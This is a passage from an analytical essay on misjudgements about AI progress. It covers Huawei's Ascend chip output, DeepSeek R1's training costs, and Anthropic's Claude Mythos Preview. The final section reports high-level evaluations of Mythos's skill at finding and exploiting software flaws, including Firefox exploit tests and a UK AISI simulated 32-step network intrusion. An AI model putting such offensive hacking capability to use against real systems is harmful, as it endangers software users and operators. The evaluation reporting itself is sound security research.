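| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

According to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*, the company also aimed for up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models. Each 910C contains two dies, so mistaking a count of dies for a count of chips doubles the estimate.

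McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate slightly above 800,000 three months before. McGuire treated that number as an extreme case, but it now looks about right. His main conclusion hardly changes, because even in that case Huawei produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is under 4%. It expects Nvidia to sell about four times as many chips as Huawei, each far more powerful.

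### The decision to sell H200s

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much better chip than any it had been allowed to sell there before. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) says the decision reportedly came from a belief that Huawei's systems already performed about as well as Nvidia's. Officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, equal to an Nvidia system with 72 of Nvidia's best chips. Tom's Hardware adds that officials expected Huawei to be able to make a few million 910Cs in 2026, several times the company's own reported target.

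The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged both points in a letter. It agreed that one CloudMatrix could outperform one Nvidia system, but noted that the CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips to do so. The committee argued that what mattered for developing AI was a country's total computing power. McGuire's figures support this objection. Even in the high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable systems from Nvidia. The officials' comparison of single systems may have been accurate, but it did not account for how many Huawei could supply.

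Nvidia had encouraged the high estimates. The Wire China obtained a report in which Nvidia warned the government that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia gave no date for this and did not mention that Huawei's chips were weaker. The argument served Nvidia's interests, because refusing to sell its chips to China would achieve little if Huawei could supply everyone anyway. But the report's numbers came from outside analysts, and its estimate of a million Ascends in 2025 was much closer to Epoch AI's later figure than the government's estimate of 200,000 was. The report's exaggerated claim was that Huawei could meet global demand. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that if Huawei could make so many chips itself, it would not have needed TSMC.

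A low estimate of Huawei's chip output suits the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls and can cite the estimate as evidence that they work. Outside supporters of the controls can do the same, and can also use a high estimate to argue for closing loopholes. Patel and colleagues, for instance, argue that the controls have held back Chinese production and that the government should enforce them more strictly. Opponents cite Huawei's progress as evidence against the controls. Balbontin (2025) says in *Backfire* that American pressure made Huawei more innovative and hurt American companies.

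Huawei wants customers to believe it can replace Nvidia, but alarm in Washington could bring tighter controls. In June 2025 Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements in AI chips.

The H200 decision was based partly on Huawei's strength, but David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China. Within days, Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported his view that China had worked out the strategy and was turning the chips down. According to Legis1, a congressional hearing in July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China. If the decision was a mistake, the harm depends on how many arrive. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power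 than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

### The Atlas 950 and the latest figures

Huawei showed its next large system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, called it a signal that China was increasingly amassing the domestic hardware it needs. The system links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, each can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. An Atlas 950 therefore has about as much computing power on paper as 17 Nvidia systems with 72 B300s each:

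(8,192 × 2) / (72 × 13.5) = 16.9.

In practice the Atlas may do worse. Any chip in the Nvidia system can exchange data with any other at full speed, but distant chips in the Atlas have to share connections. How much this slows the Atlas down depends on the software and the task, and Huawei does not publish the measurements outsiders would need to estimate it. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascends even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

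As with the Mate 60 Pro, a system on display is weak evidence of how much Huawei can supply. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of all kinds, enough for at most 130 full-sized Atlas systems. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. At the same event, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027. The admission is more credible than the launch date, because a company trying to win customers from Nvidia has little reason to invent a shortage.

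Two weeks later ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported a claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. That is plausible but weak evidence that the chips are competitive, since the US and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales there. Huawei accounted for 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for their lower performance. Neither figure measures how much computing power Chinese developers have, because they also use Nvidia chips.

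### Forecasts of Chinese lithography

How far Huawei can catch up depends partly on whether China can build its own EUV machines. Epoch AI expects China to succeed only after 2030 and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before then. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that China's equipment makers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs, though one source added that the companies were progressing faster than expected.

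SMIC has continued to improve without EUV. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* describes a later TechInsights teardown, which found that SMIC had moved to a newer process for Huawei's phone chips. That process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips.

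A forecast about EUV machines may also miss progress that doesn't depend on them. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It says the technique has increased the density of its 2026 phone processor by 54%. AI chips will be much harder to make this way, because they are larger and every layer has to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer stacks would work if each layer were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1% would if each were 800 mm². Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. American export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers, just as they didn't cover most of the equipment for SMIC's 7 nm chips before October 2022.

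## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best one OpenAI then offered to developers. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone could download and test it. News reports soon put its cost at under $6 million, and on 27 January Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. Some Americans accused DeepSeek of lying about the cost. Others concluded that AI companies would need far fewer expensive chips. DeepSeek had published enough information a month earlier to cast doubt on both views.

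### What was public before January

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the American export controls, and set up DeepSeek as a separate company in May 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was open about wanting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. "We're going to do AGI," he told the Chinese publication 暗涌Waves in a 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*.

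The company's models were better evidence of its capabilities than its ambitions were. In May 2024 it released V2, which stored conversations in a new way that cut the memory needed by about 93%. Several leading American laboratories took notice. In November, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a newsletter article introducing another interview with Liang, reported that an early version of R1 had beaten OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on several benchmarks, and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

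DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, at Christmas. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 26 December that the training cost was by far the most interesting detail. Investors had a month to read about the $5.6 million figure before they reacted to it.

### Who was surprised

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence and technology, said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek had surprised investors and the CIA but not the AI faculty she met at Stanford a couple of weeks later. They had been following the company almost since it began.

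Her remark about the CIA is hard to check because, as The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes, much of what the intelligence agencies knew is classified. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot in the autumn of 2024, so at least a few officials had heard of it. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Either the agencies gave no clear warning or senior officials paid little attention to one, as Betts found in many earlier cases. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) describes the Trump administration as seeming unprepared. That may be because it had taken office on the day DeepSeek released R1.

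The Cipher Brief also lists signs that analysts could have noticed. Chinese media published glowing profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers model developers up to ¥250 million a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. These were weak signals, because many start-ups get good press and city subsidies but never produce a strong model. V2 and the early version of R1 were much stronger signals, but analysts needed some technical knowledge to appreciate them, which probably explains why computer scientists were less surprised than officials.

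Before OpenAI released o1, the company told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handles its relations with national security officials and spoke at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The estimate was accurate, as DeepSeek caught up in about five months. But Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

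Other executives thought the lead over China was longer. In the week of R1's release, Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the United States and its allies were "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025). Release dates suggest a shorter lead. R1 came four months after o1, and V3 came seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that people most often compared it with. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind. Porat may have been counting models that American companies had not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3, which was well ahead of R1 in results that OpenAI had already published.

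People who work on AI risk made similar mistakes. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on a forum about rationality and AI risk, collected confident statements that Chinese developers hardly mattered. Several people replied that the statements had been reasonable or that the post quoted them out of context. One thought that a correct forecast before V3 would have sounded uselessly vague, because it would have said only that some unknown Chinese laboratory would do something great. That forecast would still have been useful to OpenAI.

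Many Americans also assumed that Chinese AI depended on people trained in the United States. Zegart's team used public sources to look up the 223 people who had contributed to DeepSeek's five papers, and found good records for 201 of them. Nearly all of those 201 had trained in China, and more than half had never trained anywhere else.

DeepSeek did have one advantage over OpenAI, because o1 had already shown that a model could be trained to reason. Soviet physicists similarly knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. Zegart considered R1 a replication of OpenAI's result, not a major engineering milestone.

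### How good R1 was

Much of the argument that followed treated three claims as one: that R1 was a good model, that the final training run for V3 had cost about $5.6 million, and that DeepSeek's whole effort had been cheap. The first two were true, but DeepSeek never made the third claim.

The quality of the model was the easiest to check, because DeepSeek had released the weights. DeepSeek published scores for R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six. Companies tend to publish scores that favor their own models, so Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall. Patel and colleagues judged R1 a very good model, but complained that DeepSeek mentioned only the benchmarks on which R1 led. That complaint can't be quite right if o1 led on six of the 11.

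Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that R1 had come top of his company's own leaderboard, according to GoTranscript's transcript of the interview. This was strong evidence because Wang was one of DeepSeek's sharpest critics. Some politicians were still unsure. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quoted Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" The weights had been available for nine days by then, so his staff could have asked any university laboratory to test the model.

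R1 was also less exceptional than the excitement suggested. A month earlier, Google had released a reasoning model that attracted little attention, although it was cheaper to use and scored higher on the three benchmarks Google reported.

### Checking the cost of the training run

The famous figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives the time spent on each stage of training. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each.

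| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Outsiders could check whether so few hours were enough. The amount of arithmetic in pre-training depends on the size of the model and on how much text it learns from, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words). V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Running a token through the model takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four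 more. For 14.8 trillion tokens this comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. In the reported hours, the chips could therefore have done at most

2.664 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The run needed about 35% of the chips' peak rate. Chips in a large training run never reach their peak rate, because they spend time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training on H800s usually reaches between 15% and 35% of peak. Reaching about 35% therefore took good engineering, but it was possible.

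By the same calculation, a much more expensive run would have been hard to hide. If pre-training had cost $100 million, DeepSeek would have paid for 50 million chip-hours. To use that many, its engineers would have had to either run the chips at less than 2% of their peak rate or train V3 on nearly 280 trillion tokens.

Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the published files. There is only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens, but the figure is ordinary. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as much text as it reported, the whole run would have cost only about $11 million.

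Willison was struck that Meta had needed 11 times as many chip-hours for that Llama model, although V3 seemed to be stronger. The formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so its training took

(405 × 15) / (37 × 14.8) = 11.1

times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek's saving came mainly from the design of the model, which it had described in public and tested in V2.

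DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast. The run reached only about 17% of that higher maximum speed. Epoch AI, which assumed a slower version of the H800, calculated 23%. It found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported the cost, and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

The likely reason is communication between chips. V3's experts are spread across many chips, and the model has to send each token's data to eight experts at every layer of experts. Epoch AI estimated that the outgoing transfers between machines alone could have taken 11 of the run's 55 days. With all the other transfers, communication might have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek's engineers made the chips compute and communicate at the same time. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, so that its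 data crossed the slow links between machines no more than four times and then spread over the faster links inside each machine.

This work is also evidence about which chips DeepSeek used. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with American export rules. It computes as fast as the H100, the chip American companies were using, but the connections between chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers planned the model around these slower connections. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this.

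The same paper reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported in December. Both numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows only that its account is consistent.

### What the figure left out

The calculation covers the computation in one successful training run and omits failed experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek had not claimed otherwise. Its report stated that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments", which are tests that remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

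The published figure also left out the later step from V3 to R1. In that step, the model tries many answers to the same question, such as a maths problem with a known solution, and DeepSeek scores them and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Using settings from DeepSeek's earlier papers, Epoch AI estimated that the main round of this training took about a fifth as much arithmetic as pre-training, and that the whole step cost around $1 million. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount because it would reveal how many chips the company had. DeepSeek eventually published a lower figure, $294,000, in the journal *Nature*. Jacobs reports in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* that the company used 512 H800s. The new figure was as easy to misread as the old one, because it leaves out the cost of V3, the model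 from which R1 was built.

Research usually costs much more than the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. If DeepSeek's share was in this range, all the computing behind V3 and R1 cost between $26 million and $61 million.

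DeepSeek also owned its chips, which cost far more than renting them for a few weeks. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. At that average of $32,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 may have cost about $65 million. DeepSeek also had around 150 employees and allegedly offered some recruits more than $1.3 million, so five such salaries would exceed the published cost of training V3.

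| What the figure covers | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| Final training run of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| All computing to develop V3 and R1 | $26 million to $61 million | Shares at three other companies |
| Buying the 2,048 chips and their servers | about $65 million | Average from Patel and colleagues |
| All servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

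Many news reports compared numbers from different rows. FOX Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* compared the cost of V3's final run with American models "that cost billions". A fairer comparison is with the final run of a similar American model. Patel and colleagues estimate that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched, cost tens of millions of dollars. By that estimate, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times cheaper as the FOX Business comparison implies.

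Part of that saving was normal progress. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came seven months after GPT-4o, so by that estimate, matching GPT-4o should have taken about 2.2 times less computing (4 to the power of 7/12).

DeepSeek's total spending was still small compared with OpenAI's. The $1.6 billion covered several years' worth of servers, some of which High-Flyer used for trading, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 alone.

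### What the critics got right

The entrepreneur Neal Khosla wrote on 24 January that DeepSeek was a "ccp state psyop", a psychological operation by the Chinese Communist Party. He thought DeepSeek was faking a low cost to justify a low price, so that customers would leave American companies. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduced the post.

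Khosla had a point about the price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one, so the price was poor evidence that R1 was 27 times more efficient. But the training cost was not fake, and Khosla offered no evidence that the Chinese state was involved. Deception would also have been odd, because DeepSeek published the figure in a long technical report that stated what it excluded and gave the numbers needed to check it.

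Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American defence company Anduril, made a more careful accusation four days later. IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs* (2025) quotes him as calling DeepSeek "legitimately impressive" but the $5 million figure "bogus". He said that a Chinese hedge fund was promoting the figure to slow investment in American start-ups and to profit from bets against companies such as Nvidia. Luckey was right that the model was good and that journalists had mistaken the cost of one training run for the total cost, but he was wrong to blame DeepSeek for the confusion. The fund, High-Flyer, could have profited from a fall in Nvidia's shares, but Luckey gave no evidence that it had bet against them.

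Wang told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," and said the company could not talk about the chips because of the export controls. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Elon Musk replied "Obviously".

Patel and colleagues also estimated a total of 50,000 chips, but said they were not all H100s. They estimated about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The rest were apparently H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China. Acquiring 50,000 H100s would have required smuggling on a huge scale, whereas DeepSeek could have bought most of the mixed total legally. Wang may still have been partly right, because the controls also covered the 10,000 H100s. The estimate comes from a commercial model of chip sales, so outsiders can't easily test it. The number of chips DeepSeek owned does not contradict the cost of training V3,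 which needed only 2,048 of them.

Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that anyone could have built such a model with H800s. He found it "kind of ludicrous" to think America's excellent engineers had not looked at the same ways of saving money. British rocket experts had reasoned similarly in 1943. Mortonson was probably right about the American engineers, since Patel and colleagues say leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. But if American companies already knew how to train models cheaply, it is easier to believe that DeepSeek had done so.

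The investor Gavin Baker gave the most accurate assessment at the time. On 27 January he wrote that R1 was real but that $6 million was a misleading price for it, and he quoted DeepSeek's own list of the costs that figure left out. He thought a laboratory could train such a model for that amount only if it had already spent hundreds of millions on research and had access to much larger clusters of chips. He also suspected that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. By the end of the week Trump's adviser David Sacks had said publicly that the $6 million figure covered the final training run at best.

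### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Many investors made the opposite mistake. They took $6 million as the price of competing with OpenAI and reasoned that companies would soon buy fewer Nvidia chips. Nvidia lost $600 billion, or about 17% of its value, based on Hetzner's figure of about $350 billion for a 10% fall in the shares.

Several people saw the flaw immediately. Fortune (2025) asked the next day why cheaper AI would reduce demand for the chips that run it. Companies might use the savings to train better models, and customers might use AI more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that a developer who could do a lot with a few chips could do far more with many, because extra chips allow more experiments and more users. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated two months before the crash, Liang himself had said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but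 that the bans on advanced chips were.

The 17% fall in Nvidia's share price is what one would expect if investors saw a one-in-three chance that its future profits would halve, so it does not prove they were sure demand would collapse. Investors did have some new information, since R1 had quickly become the most popular free app in Apple's store and threatened the profits of Nvidia's biggest customers. But the training cost, which bore most directly on demand for chips, had been public for a month. Investors seem to have reacted more to the sudden attention than to new evidence.

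Demand for chips did not fall. By 31 January, Patel and colleagues were reporting that rental prices for H100s and H200s had risen, partly because people wanted to run DeepSeek's models. Nvidia's shares recovered some of their losses within the week. In September 2026, Huawei still could not make enough AI chips to meet demand.

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many others repeated the phrase. It overstated the achievement, because R1 matched a model that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. The comparison fits the American reaction better, since in both cases people read too much into a real success. R1 was good evidence that DeepSeek could build a strong model, but many people wrongly concluded that chips and money no longer mattered much.

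The overreaction probably did less harm than the missile gap. Investors who sold on 27 January lost money if they missed the recovery. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers at Meta to study DeepSeek's methods, which was sensible anyway. President Trump called the news a "wake-up call" for American companies. The underestimate did little visible damage either, because DeepSeek had published its methods and American researchers could use them at once. Zegart considered it a near miss. She worried about a future surprise that would give China an advantage the United States could not overcome.

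The episode had less effect on the debate over export controls than either side hoped. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) collected the views of colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. One of them, Rush Doshi, described "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had shown that the controls were a mistake, and "downplayers", who thought it had secretly relied on advanced chips. R1 was a poor test of the controls in either case. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips while the sales were still legal, and that the controls began to have a real effect only in October 2023.

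## Claude Mythos, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be dangerous. Most of Anthropic's rivals had no way to test the model, unlike DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download. Several prominent critics called Anthropic's claim hype. British government testers then found that Mythos was clearly better at hacking than earlier models, although they did not test everything Anthropic had claimed.

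### The announcement

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

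Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their products before attackers had a similar model, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. The named partners did not include OpenAI or any Chinese company.

Everyone else had to rely mainly on what Anthropic published. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But Anthropic had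 hired the contractors and sent them the most serious-looking reports first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

Anthropic also published hashes of documents about some of the unfixed flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone with a document can compute from it, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes a document, readers can compute its hash, compare it with the one published earlier, and confirm that the company already had the document in April. Until then the hashes prove very little, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the files could be empty.

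Letting about 50 organisations use the model made Anthropic's claims more credible, because engineers at Google or Microsoft would soon have noticed if Mythos could not find flaws in their own code. This was still weaker evidence than publishing the weights would have been, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models and had some interest in the company's success.

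### The sceptics' case

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared the launch to building a bomb, threatening to drop it on people and then telling them, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was offering its partners the same amount, $100 million, in free use, although they would have to pay once that ran out.

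Altman objected to how Anthropic marketed Mythos and to keeping powerful technology in a few hands, but he did not say that the model's danger was fake. OpenAI was apparently planning a similar limited release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small set of companies.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was more dismissive. Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* quotes his post from the week of the launch: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". If he was right, Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do but believed its own claims.

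Anthropic had plenty of reasons to exaggerate, but an honest company with a real breakthrough would have had the same motives, so they are weak evidence about whether the claim was true. Observers expected Anthropic to go public that year, and a model too dangerous to release would impress investors. Anthropic also had a political message, calling the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Withholding the model may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. A Chinese technology publication noted that Claude had suffered a large outage on the day of the launch, and a company short of computing capacity has an ordinary reason to ration an expensive model.

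In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that Mythos's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities was not new. Researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known vulnerabilities in 2024, and Anthropic had already said that its previous model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport considered this solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own models until someone independent has checked it.

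Newport was right that the skill had been developing for years, but the CyberGym benchmark makes the improvement look smaller than it was. Epoch AI later found that about 5% of the benchmark's tasks are described too vaguely to solve, so the highest realistic score is about 95%. On Newport's figures, Opus 4.6 fell short of that by 28.4 points and Mythos by 11.9, which means Mythos had less than half as many avoidable failures.

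A more damaging objection concerned Anthropic's best-known demonstration, in which models had to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. But Carlini and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that the test program lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach. Firefox's developers had also already fixed the flaws. By Anthropic's figures, nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and without them the full success rate fell from 72% to 4.4%.

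Mythos and Opus 4.6 faced the same weakened program, so the demonstration was good evidence that Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, but poor evidence of how often it could break into an up-to-date browser with its defences on. Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos had got past a browser's sandboxes in another case, but in April nobody outside Anthropic could check this.

### One experiment behind many of the doubts

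LeCun was replying to a post about an experiment by AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes the experiment. Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed the relevant pieces of code to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised one flaw, but only one model fully explained another, subtler flaw.

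People who cited the experiment often left out how much help the models received. Fort gave each model the faulty piece of code, usually with some context and in one case a strong hint, whereas Mythos started from a whole program. He said he had not shown that small models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves. He also wrote that "the kind of results Anthropic describes are real".

A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when someone had fixed a flaw. Fort showed six of them the repaired code three times each, and only one correctly passed it every time. Three of the others called it vulnerable every time. This matters a great deal in a large program. Suppose that 10 of a program's 10,000 functions (separate pieces of code) are faulty, and that a model recognises all 10 but also flags a tenth of the sound ones. It raises

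10 + 0.1 × 9,990 = 1,009 alarms,

and only about 1% of them are real. Fort replied that a well-designed system around the model can narrow the search and filter out mistakes. His company has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in this way, so he had some grounds for saying so, as well as a product to sell.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in security testing, describes a fairer comparison. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the files containing the same two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and pointing them to the exact function helped only a little.

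The sceptics also had less independent evidence than they appeared to have. Newport cited AISLE's experiment, a similar finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, and the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting AISLE. Schneier was also relying on AISLE, and reportedly advises the company. Newport had in effect counted one experiment three times, the mistake that Heuer warned intelligence analysts about.

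Evidence from real software was mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had Mythos check its code in May. It found one minor vulnerability, and he called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Fort says that AISLE then found six more that Mythos had missed. But several AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so few easy flaws were left.

Firefox's developers had the opposite experience. They fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and Mythos had found 271 of them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, developers had mostly regarded AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop". Mozilla had nothing obvious to gain by overstating the number of security holes in its own browser.

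### The British test

The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. It had been measuring models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with many earlier ones on the same tasks.

Some of these tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

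Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intrusion requires an attacker to combine many. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and must move across several machines to reach a protected database and steal its data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and that the model works alone with standard security-testing tools. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allowed the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

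Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed "Cooling Tower", a separate simulation of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so UK AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

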